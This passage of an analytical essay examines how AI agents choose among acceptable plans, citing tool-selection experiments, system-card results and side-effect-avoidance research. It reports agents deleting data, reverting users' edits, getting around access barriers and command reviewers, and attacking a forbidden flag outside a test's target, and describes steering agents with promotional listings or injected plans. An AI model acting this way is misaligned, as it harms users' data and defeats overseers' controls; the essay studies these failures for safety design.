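Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that promotional wording had little consistent influence. But they compared 50 real tools that differed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of any one feature hard to detect. Experiments that change only the wording are better evidence, and a later one, Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agrees with Faghih's result. Wang wrote pairs of listings that differed only in praise with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution, did about as well as a single superlative. When the listings were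 identical, the first tool got 86% of the picks and the second got 14%. Wang calls these results provisional until independent raters have finished checking the phrases.

The most recent experiment, which ran in August and September 2026, tested the inputs that a tool accepts. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, began from the listings of 367,174 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Among 169 tools called "send_email", they counted 78 different sets of inputs. They then built tools for five tasks that differed in one field at a time (the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the inputs) and offered them to five models. They modelled the chance of picking tool i as proportional to

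exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the field (for descriptions, the fuller version) and 0 if it doesn't, and γᵢ is the effect of its position. Between two tools in equally good positions, the odds of picking the one with x = 1 are e^β to one.

The inputs had the largest effect. Among the effects that differed clearly from zero, the median β was 3.82 for inputs (odds of about 46 to one) and 1.48 for server names (about 4.4 to one). The tools' own names rarely mattered. When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials.

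This seems to contradict Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that inputs mattered least. But they scrambled only the inputs' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed the inputs' names and grouping. Names and structure may also help explain why the models in the earlier study still had preferences when the rest of the listing was random.

### Options that only look tied

Some of these preferences may come from the models' estimates of what will work, in which case they aren't tie-breakers. Renaming an email tool's input from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of picks to between 1% and 10%, though it would have sent the same email. Renaming the input to "receiver" left the share between 35% and 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an account number rather than an email address, and the drop disappeared when both inputs had the same description. A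 model that avoids "recipient_id" may be choosing the tool that looks more likely to succeed. If so, it is behaving more like a maximiser than a satisficer, since the other tool would almost certainly have been good enough.

A true tie-breaker should stop mattering when only one option is acceptable. Li and colleagues tested this with two email tools, one of which could also send a copy to a second person. When the request did not mention a copy, models took whichever tool came first in 81% to 100% of trials. When the request did mention one, all five models in every valid trial chose the tool that could send it, even when that tool came second. Wang similarly found that GPT-5.4-nano's preference for the first tool vanished when one tool didn't cover the place or language in the request.

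Praise did sway the models when a tool failed a numeric requirement. Some of Wang's tools had a limit too small for the job, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4-nano picked such a tool 16% of the time when its listing had no praise and 51% of the time when it did. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0% and 21%. In these cases praise changed which options passed the model's check, so an influence that would be harmless among equally good tools caused tasks to fail.

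A model's position bias can also vary between experiments. In exploratory trials with two neutral listings, Wang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the first tool only 21% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the same model always took the first of two order-placing tools when they differed in names or descriptions. The experiments used different tasks, prompts and settings, any of which might explain the reversal. So a developer who measures how an agent breaks ties in one application can't assume it will break them the same way in another.

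Blankenstein and colleagues also separated the tie-breaker from the rest of the choice. A small model listed the tools that could handle a request, and the researchers drew one at random. Of the listed tools, 99.6% could do the job, though the model missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The random draw made GPT-4.1 mini's heavily skewed picks nearly even in most groups. The requests and suitable tools had not changed, so most of the skew had come from how GPT-4.1 mini chose among those tools.

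These experiments show that language models have strong and rather arbitrary tie-breakers, but they don't show how models choose when some options are destructive, because nearly all the tools were harmless. The closest case is a tool in Wang's study that asked for access to data it did not need. Praising the tool raised its share of selections by at most three percentage points, but the request explicitly stated that the task needed no personal data.

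### Coding agents that undo a user's work

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can delete files and rewrite a project's history. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt this when they came across edits the user had made while the model was working. So it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

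A new test then measured whether models preserve the user's changes and avoid destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, where higher is better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the same training. If the score is the share of cases that a model handled safely, GPT-5.2-Codex still failed in about a quarter of them. The effect of the training is hard to isolate because the score rose by 0.05 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model trained this way, but had already risen by 0.04 with GPT-5.1-Codex.

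OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and test, and reports that OpenAI now also instructs the command-line version of the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

An agent can revert a user's edit for more than one reason. Suppose an agent is adding a feature and the user changes a line in the same file. The agent can work around the change or restore the old file with one command. If the feature would work either way, the two plans are tied, and the agent may restore the file because that plan is shorter or common in its training data. If the user's change breaks the new feature, an agent that is trying to succeed has a reason to restore the file, because doing so makes success more likely. The edits in OpenAI's training conflicted with the agent's work, which suggests the second explanation, but the score doesn't distinguish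 between the two.

It would help to have the simulated user edit a file unrelated to the task. An agent that still reverted the edit would gain nothing by it, so the cause would be habit. An agent that reverted only the edits in its way would be showing a goal that competes with the user's interests.

### Office tasks with a safe way to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a "confirmation policy", which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

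| Share of tests with this outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

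Luna and Terra, two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family, each took destructive actions in 2.4% of tests without the policy and in none with it.

A safe route always existed, so no agent had to do damage to finish. That makes these tests better evidence about tie-breaking than most. But a safe route may be slower or less certain than a harmful one, and then the two are tied only for an agent whose threshold for an acceptable plan is low enough. Sol's destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero when it received the policy's instructions about asking first, so it probably had no strong reason to take them. Sol may instead have found no other way to finish, in which case the policy would probably have lowered the number of tasks it finished. The table gives rates of harm but not of completion, so it can't rule this out.

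Some of the harm may be plain error. An agent that deletes the wrong one of two similarly named folders has misidentified its target, rather than broken a tie or acted on a preference for deleting that folder. OpenAI deliberately included similar-looking resources, so such errors may account for a good part of the figures.

Astra's zeros also need some caution, because an agent that does damage in about 0.3% of runs would still get through 1,000 runs without an incident about 5% of the time. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and it lists the model's awareness of being tested among the limits on its evidence.

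### Problems where the permitted route fails

Other tests in the same card look much less like ties. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI took some of ExploitGym's hardest problems and hid a second flag in the software that runs the test, outside the system the agent was supposed to attack. Reaching this second flag took about as much effort as solving one of the easier problems. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, an incident that centred on hard ExploitGym problems.

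At its highest reasoning effort and without the usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. The forbidden route had a much higher pass rate in the odds formula, so the two routes were not equally good ways of getting a flag, and any agent whose only aim is a flag has a reason to take the forbidden one. That goal favours the harmful plan, and changing the tie-breaker would not change this.

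Even so, 55.4% doesn't imply that Sol was strongly inclined to cheat at any given moment. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of turning to the forbidden flag after each failed attempt at the proper one. After 27 failures, the probability that it has done so is 1 − 0.97²⁷, or about 56%. A small chance repeated over many failures can thus produce the same figure as a strong preference. Looking at when the attacks begin would distinguish the two, since a strong preference would show up after the first few failures.

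Another test puts a barrier in the agent's way, such as an "access denied" error, and records whether the agent looks for a way around it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes. OpenAI wanted the agent to respect the barrier, even if that left the task unfinished. An agent that goes around the barrier has put finishing the task above the restriction, so this too looks like a competing goal.

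A third result is closer to a tie. In Codex, a second model can review a risky command and block it. OpenAI started each run just after such a refusal, when the agent could stop, look for a safer alternative, try a similar command or get around the reviewer. Sol broke the rules in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. Only 0.3% of runs involved getting around the reviewer. Astra did neither. The retries may just reflect the common programming habit of retrying what has failed, although the refusal message told the agent not to.

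### Ordinary work

Destructive actions are much rarer when the tasks are not chosen to provoke them. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about Codex, cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as giving rates of destructive behaviour of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in a simulation of internal use. Sol's rate was about 150 times as high in the workplace tests without the confirmation policy, but harm was also defined differently in the two measurements, so the ratio reflects differences in both task difficulty and grader strictness.

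Newer models have not improved steadily by this measure. The rate rose about sixfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and then Astra did better. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These flags cover much more than destroying data, such as giving an automated program broader permissions than a task needs.

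OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Overeagerness works like a competing goal that favours whichever plan finishes soonest or most surely. Reading permissions too broadly makes the set of acceptable plans larger than the user intended, so the agent's tie-breaker can select a destructive plan even when the agent has no reason to prefer it.

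### Harm that the model recognises

Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes that model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic has tested for destructive actions with a synthetic backend and by resampling transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Resampling is well suited to studying tie-breaking because having a model continue many times from the same point shows how often it proposes each course of action.

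Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, which examine a network's internal activity, indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If the analyses are right, the model is not misunderstanding what the user allows in these cases.

A model can recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway without having a goal that outweighs the harm, because it may be indifferent to the harm. For example, a satisficer may have accurately recorded that a data volume holds the only copy of someone's work, and still wipe it because nothing in its goal counts the loss. Recognition would be evidence of a competing goal if the model avoided the same action whenever it brought no advantage. If the model took the action about as often with or without an advantage, indifference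 and a bad tie-breaker would explain it better.

### The count that is missing

To measure a lean, we need to know what share of the acceptable plans is destructive, and none of the system cards reports this. If each of OpenAI's office tasks had ten acceptable plans, one of them destructive, a uniform pick would do damage 10% of the time, and Sol's 2.9% would be a lean away from destruction. If each task had 100 acceptable plans, one of them destructive, a uniform pick would do damage 1% of the time, and 2.9% would be a lean towards destruction.

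Blankenstein and colleagues could compare models with a uniform random choice because they knew that each group had exactly five suitable tools. The same method would work for destructive plans in a small enough setting. In the server example, researchers could run all six plans in an isolated copy of the server to confirm that each frees 10 GB, then give the agent the task 300 times and record which plan it carried out. An agent that chose uniformly at random would do damage about 100 times, give or take 16. An agent that did damage only 12 times would have a strong bias against the destructive plans.

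Two further changes would show why the agent chooses the plan it does. Researchers could give it a written list of the six plans, then reorder the list or reword the descriptions. A shift in its choices would point to a tie-breaker, as it did in the tool experiments. They could also test the agent with and without a bonus for freeing extra space, which favours wiping the volume. If the agent wiped the volume only when offered the bonus, its goal would be responsible.

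The list would make the experiment less realistic, since an agent at work has to think of the plans itself and a list may suggest some it would never have proposed. Without a list, researchers again have to decide what counts as one plan. They could group the agent's actions by their effect on the server, as people do when they describe the six plans. They would need to fix the grouping before the runs began, because otherwise they could adjust the baseline afterwards to make almost any agent look safe.

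## Can designers set the tie-breaker themselves?

Armstrong concluded from the cream cheese example that designers have to build in any restraint they want from a satisficer, including minimal impact on the world. They can tell the agent to minimise side effects, rank several goals, randomise on purpose, or give the agent a target to hit instead of a threshold to clear. Each method sets an explicit rule for choosing among acceptable plans.

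### The least impact that still does the job

The most direct rule is to choose the plan x that minimizes n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The "well-behaved" satisficer in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer* follows this rule, with n covering both effort and harm. A designer who cares only about harm can instead let n measure how much a plan changes the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if someone gave it a simple or dangerous goal.

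Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, worked out narrower definitions for planning programs. These programs describe a situation as a list of facts, each true or false, and a plan either reaches the goal or fails to. A side effect is any change that the goal did not ask for. The researchers counted side effects in three ways:

- facts changed;
- goals blocked, meaning goals that another agent could have reached before the plan and can't reach after it;
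- plans broken, meaning that another agent's intended way of reaching its goal no longer works.

In their example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. It can also clean up to three cells, and if it cleans the right ones, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new route. The beaver still can't reach the wood, so one goal is blocked and two plans are broken, counting the raccoon's original route.

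To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turned the task into an ordinary search for the plan with the lowest total penalty. After reaching the goal, the planner must take one bookkeeping action for every fact that the goal doesn't mention. The action adds a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed and nothing otherwise, so the plan with the lowest total changes the fewest facts. To count blocked goals, the planner saves the situation that the truck leaves behind, tries to reach one animal's goal from there, restores the saved situation and does the same for the next animal, adding a penalty for every goal it can't reach. If each penalty is the probability that the goal comes next, the plan with the lowest total is the least likely to block the next goal.

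They tried this on 12 small problems, two of which repeat another problem with irrelevant objects added. This table totals the results for the other ten.

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Plans broken, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the cost of its own plan | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Plans broken | not reported | 11 | not reported |
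| Goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer facts helped the other agents only a little. To protect the other agents' plans, the planner had to count them. This took between 5 and 10 seconds per problem after translation, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Counting blocked goals took between 14 and 97 seconds. An agent with a large task may not have time for the extra search.

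The planner also has to know which goals other agents might have, and it considers only what they can do immediately after it finishes. It can't protect a vase if its list of facts doesn't include whether the vase is broken. Some side effects are changes to what others know or believe. For example, someone who sees a person pick up their car keys will infer that the person is going out. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) found in *Epistemic Side Effects* that an existing method could avoid such changes only in certain cases.

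Designers can also make other agents' interests part of the reward. In *Be Considerate* (2022), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds with a reward that included what others could expect to earn afterwards. By changing the weight on that part, they could make the agents' behaviour range from self-centred to selfless. Another option is to let a person break the tie. The talk *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists programs that produce a varied set of plans and ask someone to pick the best. That person must be able to recognise the harm from a description of the plan, and nobody has time to do this for thousands of choices a day.

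### Ranking several goals

In reinforcement learning, designers can set the tie-breaker by ranking rewards in order of priority. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) gave algorithms that maximise the first reward and then, among the policies that do so, the second. They proved that the algorithms converge to such policies and used the algorithms to impose safety constraints.

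A strict ranking leaves the second reward little to decide. If the server agent ranks freed space first, wiping the volume, deleting the backups and adding disks wins outright, and harm never enters. If it ranks avoiding harm first, and every useful plan has even a slight risk, it does nothing. A threshold on the first reward makes room for the second. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual rule, which caps the value of each reward at its threshold:

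Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a)).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total of reward i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and τᵢ is the threshold. Suppose the threshold for the task is 8 and two actions are worth 12 and 9. Both count as 8, so the agent uses the second reward to choose between them.

The capped rule can go wrong when the agent applies it one step at a time. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for such ranked tasks were heuristics without guarantees, and that some failed to reach the goal. A hypothetical delivery robot could fail this way if it earns 10 for delivering a parcel, has a threshold of 8, and loses a point of its second reward for every metre it drives. Setting off now and waiting a minute are both worth 10, because the robot could still deliver the parcel after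 waiting. Both count as 8, so the second reward decides, and it favours waiting. The robot faces the same choice every minute and never delivers the parcel.

### When the impact measure is wrong

An agent that minimises impact is an optimiser again, so any mistake in how it measures impact can determine which plan it carries out. In one of the ten planning problems, the planner that minimised changed facts reduced them from six to two, but its plan blocked another agent's goal that was still achievable under the ordinary plan.

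A measure can also be too broad. If impact means any difference from the starting state, an agent can lower its score by stopping other people from changing things. The planning experiments couldn't reveal this problem because only the planner acts in them.

Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, tried to avoid listing what matters. In his scheme, one agent designs a blank satisficer, and people later give it a goal u. The designing agent wants u to be high and some other quantity v to be low, but doesn't know what u and v are. A second agent, which mostly wants v to be high, can veto the design. The first agent wouldn't build a satisficer that would raise v much, and the second would veto one that would lower it much. Since v could be almost anything, Armstrong hoped the satisficer would have to leave nearly everything alone.

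A commenter objected that if no candidate for v resembles human values, the satisficer could destroy what people value without changing the expected value of any candidate. Armstrong replied that killing or lobotomising everyone would make almost any v easier to pursue, because fewer people would resist, so the rule would count it as a large impact. The commenter then described a way around the rule. Suppose v can range from −1 to 1 and would be 0 if nobody interfered. The satisficer could toss a coin and hand the world to a maximiser of v on heads and a maximiser of −v on tails, which would leave the expected value of v at 0. The commenter thought Armstrong's rule might still work if the candidates gave human values a reasonable probability, which would require someone to specify those values at least roughly.

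A designer who distrusts minimisation can instead set a second threshold and accept any plan whose impact is low enough, but this brings back ties. In the 500 GB version of the server task, adding a disk had a harm score of 0, deleting the backups 10 and wiping the volume 100. With a limit of 20, adding a disk and deleting the backups are both acceptable, and a uniform pick deletes the backups half the time. With a limit of 5, only adding a disk is acceptable. The second threshold helps only as far as it removes bad plans, so the designer has to know where harm begins on the scale.

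### Randomising on purpose

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) consider random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure in itself, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That is true if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, but in the 10 GB server task they make up a third.

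Randomising spreads the risk of harm without removing it. Suppose a designer who knows nothing about the six server plans picks one and builds it into the agents on ten servers. There is a one in three chance that all ten lose data, and otherwise none do. If each agent draws its own plan instead, the average number of damaged servers is still about 3.3. The chance of losing all ten falls to one in 59,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 98%. Separate draws are better if the surviving servers can restore the others, but much worse if a single failure would be a disaster.

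Dima and colleagues also suggest a compromise between drawing at random and minimising a harm score. The agent picks action a with a probability proportional to

exp(−β g(a)),

where g(a) is the harm score and β controls how much the score counts. At β = 0 the pick is uniform, and as β grows it approaches strict minimisation. They advise against going all the way, because unintended consequences of optimisation are a source of danger in themselves.

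The next table applies the formula to the six server plans using two invented scores. The accurate score gives 0 to the four harmless plans, 10 to deleting the backups and 100 to wiping the volume. The flawed score counts the folders a plan changes: 1 for deleting the backups, 2 for adding a disk, 3 for compressing archives, 4 for removing logs, 5 for clearing the cache and 10 for wiping the volume.

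| How much the score counts | Risk with the accurate score | Risk with the flawed score |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (uniform pick) | 33% | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 43% |
| β = 2 | almost 0 | 86% |
| Strict minimisation | 0 | 100% |

A small β limits the damage from an inaccurate score. Here it also adds almost no risk when the score is accurate, partly because that score separates the plans widely. If deleting the backups scored 1 instead of 10, the risk of choosing that plan at β = 0.5 would be about 13%.

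### A target instead of a threshold

Jobst Heitzig, one of Dima's co-authors, works with the SatisfIA project on agents that aim for a target, called an aspiration. A satisficer with a target of at least 2.5 apples accepts six, whereas an aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected number exactly 2.5 and uses any remaining freedom to choose safer actions.

*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* presents the basic algorithm, using a household robot as the example. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there in time two times out of three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

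1. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest number of apples it could expect afterwards. The range is 0 to 0 for staying at home, 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for public transport.
2. It gives each action its own target, as close to 2.5 as the action's range allows. The targets are 0, 3 and 2.5.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below 2.5 and one whose target is at or above it.
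4. It chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the average come out right.
5. After acting, it sets a new target for the situation it is in and starts again.

Suppose it picks staying at home and walking in step 3. If E is the overall target, E⁻ the lower action's target and E⁺ the higher one's, the probability of the higher action is

p = (E − E⁻) / (E⁺ − E⁻) = (2.5 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 5/6.

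So five times out of six, the robot walks to the market, where its target is now 3, and buys one pack. Its average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the robot picks public transport instead, it can use it every time, because the target of 2.5 lies within that action's range, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys one pack three times out of four and two packs otherwise. The average is again 2.5.

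The robot could reach the same average with a much cruder method, by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then collecting either as many apples as possible or as few as possible.

| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Maximise or minimise throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 |

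The crude method would be catastrophic for larger tasks. If the target were a pre-industrial global temperature, the agent might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer has the same loophole and could follow an extreme plan 85% of the time. A target for the average doesn't rule out extreme plans, so whether the robot avoids them depends on which actions it picks in step 3. The proof that it hits the target holds for any pick, so designers can choose the tie-breaker used in that step.

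Dima and colleagues extend the algorithm to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The agent freely selects one action from all those available, adds others to balance it, and makes the first as probable as the targets allow. Their safety criteria would guide these choices. One is staying close to a default policy, perhaps learned from watching people do similar tasks. Another is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it broke down. In the simplest case, a state with k moves that each lead to a different final state has a disordering potential of log k. Avoiding high values keeps the agent out of states from which it could bring about a very wide range of outcomes.

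Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about random picks doesn't cover an agent that uses these criteria, because the criteria depend on more than the expected total. That doesn't show the criteria work, and Dima and colleagues don't test whether they prevent harm. Their numerical experiments measured how many rounds one part of the algorithm needs. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct and that no state ever recurs. It covers only the average, which suits a household that buys apples every week, since surpluses and shortages even out, but gives little assurance for a task that happens once.

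### Betting on how a tie will break

A designer who sets only a threshold is relying on ties breaking in their favour. Game theorists make this assumption explicit in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower then responds. Here the designer is the leader and chooses the agent's goal, while the agent is the follower and chooses a plan. The payoffs are invented.

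| Designer's choice | Agent clears the cache | Agent wipes the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: free 10 GB | designer 5, agent 1 | designer −100, agent 1 |
| Same goal, with a small penalty for lost data | designer 4.9, agent 1 | designer −100, agent 0.99 |
| No agent, do the job by hand | designer 2 | designer 2 |

The agent is indifferent under the plain goal in the first row. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower does what is best for the leader, so the designer expects 5 and uses the agent. In a weak one, the follower does what is worst for the leader, so the designer expects −100 and would rather do the job by hand and get 2.

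Real ties usually break somewhere in between. If the agent wipes the volume with probability q, the plain goal is worth 5(1 − q) − 100q, which beats doing the job by hand only if q is below 3/105, or about 2.9%. Even the generator based on an experienced administrator's habits, which produced a destructive plan 4% of the time, would be too risky if each such plan were worth −100.

Game theorists often assume the strong version, which is reasonable for ordinary followers because the leader can usually make a small concession that turns the follower's indifference into a preference. The penalty in the second row does this and lowers the designer's payoff by 0.1. An agent that maximises its payoff now prefers clearing the cache, which gives it 1 instead of 0.99, and the designer expects 4.9 whichever way ties break.

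The concession doesn't work on a satisficer. If its threshold is 0.95, it accepts a plan scoring 0.99 as readily as one scoring 1, so it may still wipe the volume. Wiping the volume stays acceptable until the penalty exceeds 0.05. A designer therefore can't justify optimism the way game theorists do. Where the harm would be severe, it is safer to assume the weak equilibrium until someone has measured how often the agent picks destructive plans.

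### Steering an agent that doesn't care

Other people can also break a tie. If a maximiser is exactly indifferent between two plans, an outsider can determine its choice by adding a bonus of 0.001 to one of them. The designer can respond by adding 0.002 to the other, and the maximiser will then choose that one. If one plan is already slightly better, the outsider can get the other chosen only by adding a bonus larger than the difference.

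A satisficer is harder to bribe than a maximizer, because a better offer gives it no reason to abandon a plan that is already good enough. But anyone who controls the order in which it considers plans can get it to carry out any acceptable plan by putting that plan first. They can't make it carry out a plan that falls below the threshold, though a low threshold excludes few plans.

An outsider doesn't need control of the whole sequence. Suppose they can slip in 1% of the proposals an agent considers, and every one of these is a harmful plan that meets the threshold. If a fraction a of the other proposals pass, the first plan to pass is the outsider's with probability

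0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99a).

This is about 2% on an easy task, where half of the other proposals pass, and about 91% on a hard task, where one in 1,000 passes. Language-model agents are exposed to this kind of influence because much of what shapes their proposals is text written by strangers, such as the tool listings in Faghih's experiments.

The agent could instead collect all the acceptable plans and draw one at random, which makes their order irrelevant. An outsider who can add to the list can still bias the draw by adding copies of a plan. In the server example, six slightly reworded versions of the plan to wipe the volume would raise the share of destructive plans from two in six to eight in twelve, unless the agent groups plans by their effects before it draws.

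A designer who fixes the search order and stops others from changing it gets an agent that outsiders can't easily bribe or redirect. Whether this is good depends on the designer. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues warn in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that their techniques could also produce plans that reach a goal while deliberately restricting what others can do afterwards. Checking only whether the truck reached the factory would not reveal those restrictions.
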